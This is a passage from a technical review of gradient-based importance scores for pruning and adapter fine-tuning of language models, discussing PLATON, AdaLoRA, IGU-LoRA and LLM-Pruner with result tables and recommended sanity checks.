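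Engineers prefer gradients to curvature or direct measurement because gradients take less computation. This does not explain why they prefer gradients to weight magnitude, which needs no input data, as He and Xiao point out for weight-based criteria in general.

### Task information, groups and diminishing returns

Unlike a weight's magnitude, its gradient depends on the data used to compute it, so it can show which parameters matter for a particular task. This is clearly valuable in elastic weight consolidation, since constraining all parameters equally failed. Li and colleagues also found that squared gradients, averaged over each group of parameters, were better than dataset size at predicting which datasets are useful to train on before others.

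The evidence is weaker for choosing which parameters to train. Ploner and Akbik's mask computed from Wikipedia text did almost as well as the one computed from task data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that AdaLoRA divided ranks similarly across tasks and models, favouring late layers and feed-forward matrices, so a fixed rule might do as well. But Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), using a modified score in *IGU-LoRA*, found that the division varied considerably between a reading task and a mathematics task.

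Gradient scores also work for whole groups of weights. Molchanov and colleagues showed this for filters, where keeping the signs of w·g when summing over the group worked best. In LLM-Pruner, dropping the signs worked better on LLaMA and far worse on ChatGLM. LLM-Pruner computes its gradients from only ten short passages, so the signed total may be mostly noise.

More elaborate scores often add little. On LLaMA-7B, LLM-Pruner's squared products beat its absolute products by 0.1 points before retraining and 0.8 points after. Laurent and colleagues similarly found little gain from adding diagonal curvature in image networks. But these results only show that gradient scores are competitive with scores that require more computation. AdaLoRA's strength score is simpler than gradient scores and can be competitive with them.

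### Smoothing noisy scores

Some methods prune gradually during fine-tuning and recompute |w·g| on every batch. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *PLATON*, showed that these scores can vary by orders of magnitude from batch to batch, so weights keep switching between pruned and active. PLATON keeps two running averages for each weight. With I as the current value of |w·g|, they are

Ī ← β₁·Ī + (1 − β₁)·I

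Ū ← β₂·Ū + (1 − β₂)·|I − Ī|

The score is Ī·Ū. The average Ī smooths out sudden drops, and the average Ū measures how much the importance estimate fluctuates. Multiplying by Ū protects weights whose importance is uncertain, on the theory that they should be evaluated for longer.

Because the score multiplies the average of I by its average fluctuation, a weight with I = 1 on every batch has a score that falls towards zero, while a weight that alternates between 0 and 1 scores about 0.23. Real gradients are never that steady. If each weight's gradients follow a bell curve around zero, both averages are proportional to |w| times the spread of the gradient, and multiplying them leaves the ranking unchanged. The average fluctuation therefore matters mainly for weights with unusually erratic or steady gradients.

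The table shows results for BERT-base with 90% of the weights removed.

| Score | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ī·Ū (PLATON) | 90.5 | 65.3 | 44.3 |
| Ī alone | 89.4 | 63.6 | 42.8 |
| Ū alone | 89.3 | 64.3 | 40.6 |
| Ī/Ū | 80.9 | 56.7 | did not converge |

Adding the uncertainty term to smoothing improves scores by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The comparison has no unsmoothed version, so it doesn't measure the effect of smoothing alone. On the question-answering test SQuAD, PLATON beat magnitude pruning by 5.6 points at 90% sparsity but by only 0.2 at 50%, so it is of little use for moderate pruning.

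PLATON stores two averages per weight in addition to the two that Adam keeps. As 32-bit numbers, PLATON's averages take 8 bytes per weight, or 56 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. AdaLoRA uses the same formula but needs much less memory for it because it scores only its small added matrices. It used less than 1% more memory than LoRA and took 11% to 18% more time per epoch.

### Looking beyond the current point

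IGU-LoRA addresses a different weakness, that a gradient describes the loss only at the weight's current value. Cui and colleagues replace the gradient in |w·g| with its average along a path from zero to the current value. For a single weight, this removes the error completely. In the earlier example with L = e^(−w) and w = 5, the first-order estimate of the increase in loss was 0.034. The average gradient along the path is −0.199, and multiplying its magnitude by 5 gives the true increase, 0.993.

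IGU-LoRA, however, scales a whole adapter matrix along the path at once. For the two interchangeable weights, with loss L = (a + b − 2)² and both weights at 1, this gives each weight a score of 2. The scores add up to 4, which is how much the loss rises when both weights are removed, but removing only one raises it by 1. The method therefore divides a joint effect between the weights and does not measure the effect of removing each one alone.

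An accurate average would take about 20 gradient computations per batch, so Cui and colleagues sample one intermediate point and combine its gradient with those at the two end points. Their formula, as printed, undoes part of the intended correction because it gives the end points half of the total weight, instead of the twentieth they would have in the full 20-interval average. They also divide by the uncertainty term, whereas PLATON multiplies by it.

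They tested these choices on the small language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B:

| Method | BoolQ (reading) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 80.32 | 33.27 |
| IGU-LoRA without the path | 81.87 | 33.76 |
| IGU-LoRA, multiplying by uncertainty | 82.28 | 33.69 |
| IGU-LoRA | 82.45 | 34.16 |

The path itself adds 0.6 and 0.4 points, and the second gain is about five test questions. Most of the improvement over AdaLoRA on BoolQ comes from other differences between the methods. Changing division to multiplication makes little difference here, although division severely hurt results in PLATON. Switching off part of an adapter probably does much less harm than deleting 90% of a pretrained model's weights.

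Training on BoolQ took 0.87 hours with IGU-LoRA, 0.73 with AdaLoRA and 0.42 with LoRA, and all three used nearly the same amount of memory. On Llama-2-7B, IGU-LoRA scored 0.5 points higher than AdaLoRA on average, but it trained twice as many parameters (40 million versus 20 million).

### Checks before relying on a score

Anyone using a gradient score should first compare it with random selection, drawing the same number of weights or groups from the same kinds of matrix several times. Random selection needs no scoring, and comparing against it showed that LLM-Pruner's usual score failed on ChatGLM. Without that comparison, an accuracy of 36% might have looked like a normal effect of pruning.

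In fine-tuning, the score and the random control each need their own learning-rate search, as in Ploner and Akbik's experiments. Penalty methods likewise need λ to be tuned separately for each score. Van de Ven found that different ways of computing the Fisher score needed values of λ that differed by orders of magnitude. When Li and colleagues substituted Adam's average, accuracy on one image benchmark was 61.5% without rescaling and 75.3% with it. A poor result may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the ranking.

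Shuffling the mask within each layer, as Frankle and colleagues did, shows whether any advantage over random selection comes from which weights are selected or only from how many are selected in each layer. For adapters, the equivalent test is to keep the same set of ranks but assign them to matrices at random.

For pruning, it also helps to measure the real change in loss for a sample of weights or groups from across the whole range of scores. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing every head on LLM-Pruner's ten passages would require processing only about 1.3 million tokens. Its roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons would need sampling. Removing everything selected for pruning at once then shows how much interactions raise the loss beyond the sum of the separate changes. Feng and colleagues found that if long retraining will follow, a brief retraining trial is a better guide than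 the loss just after pruning.
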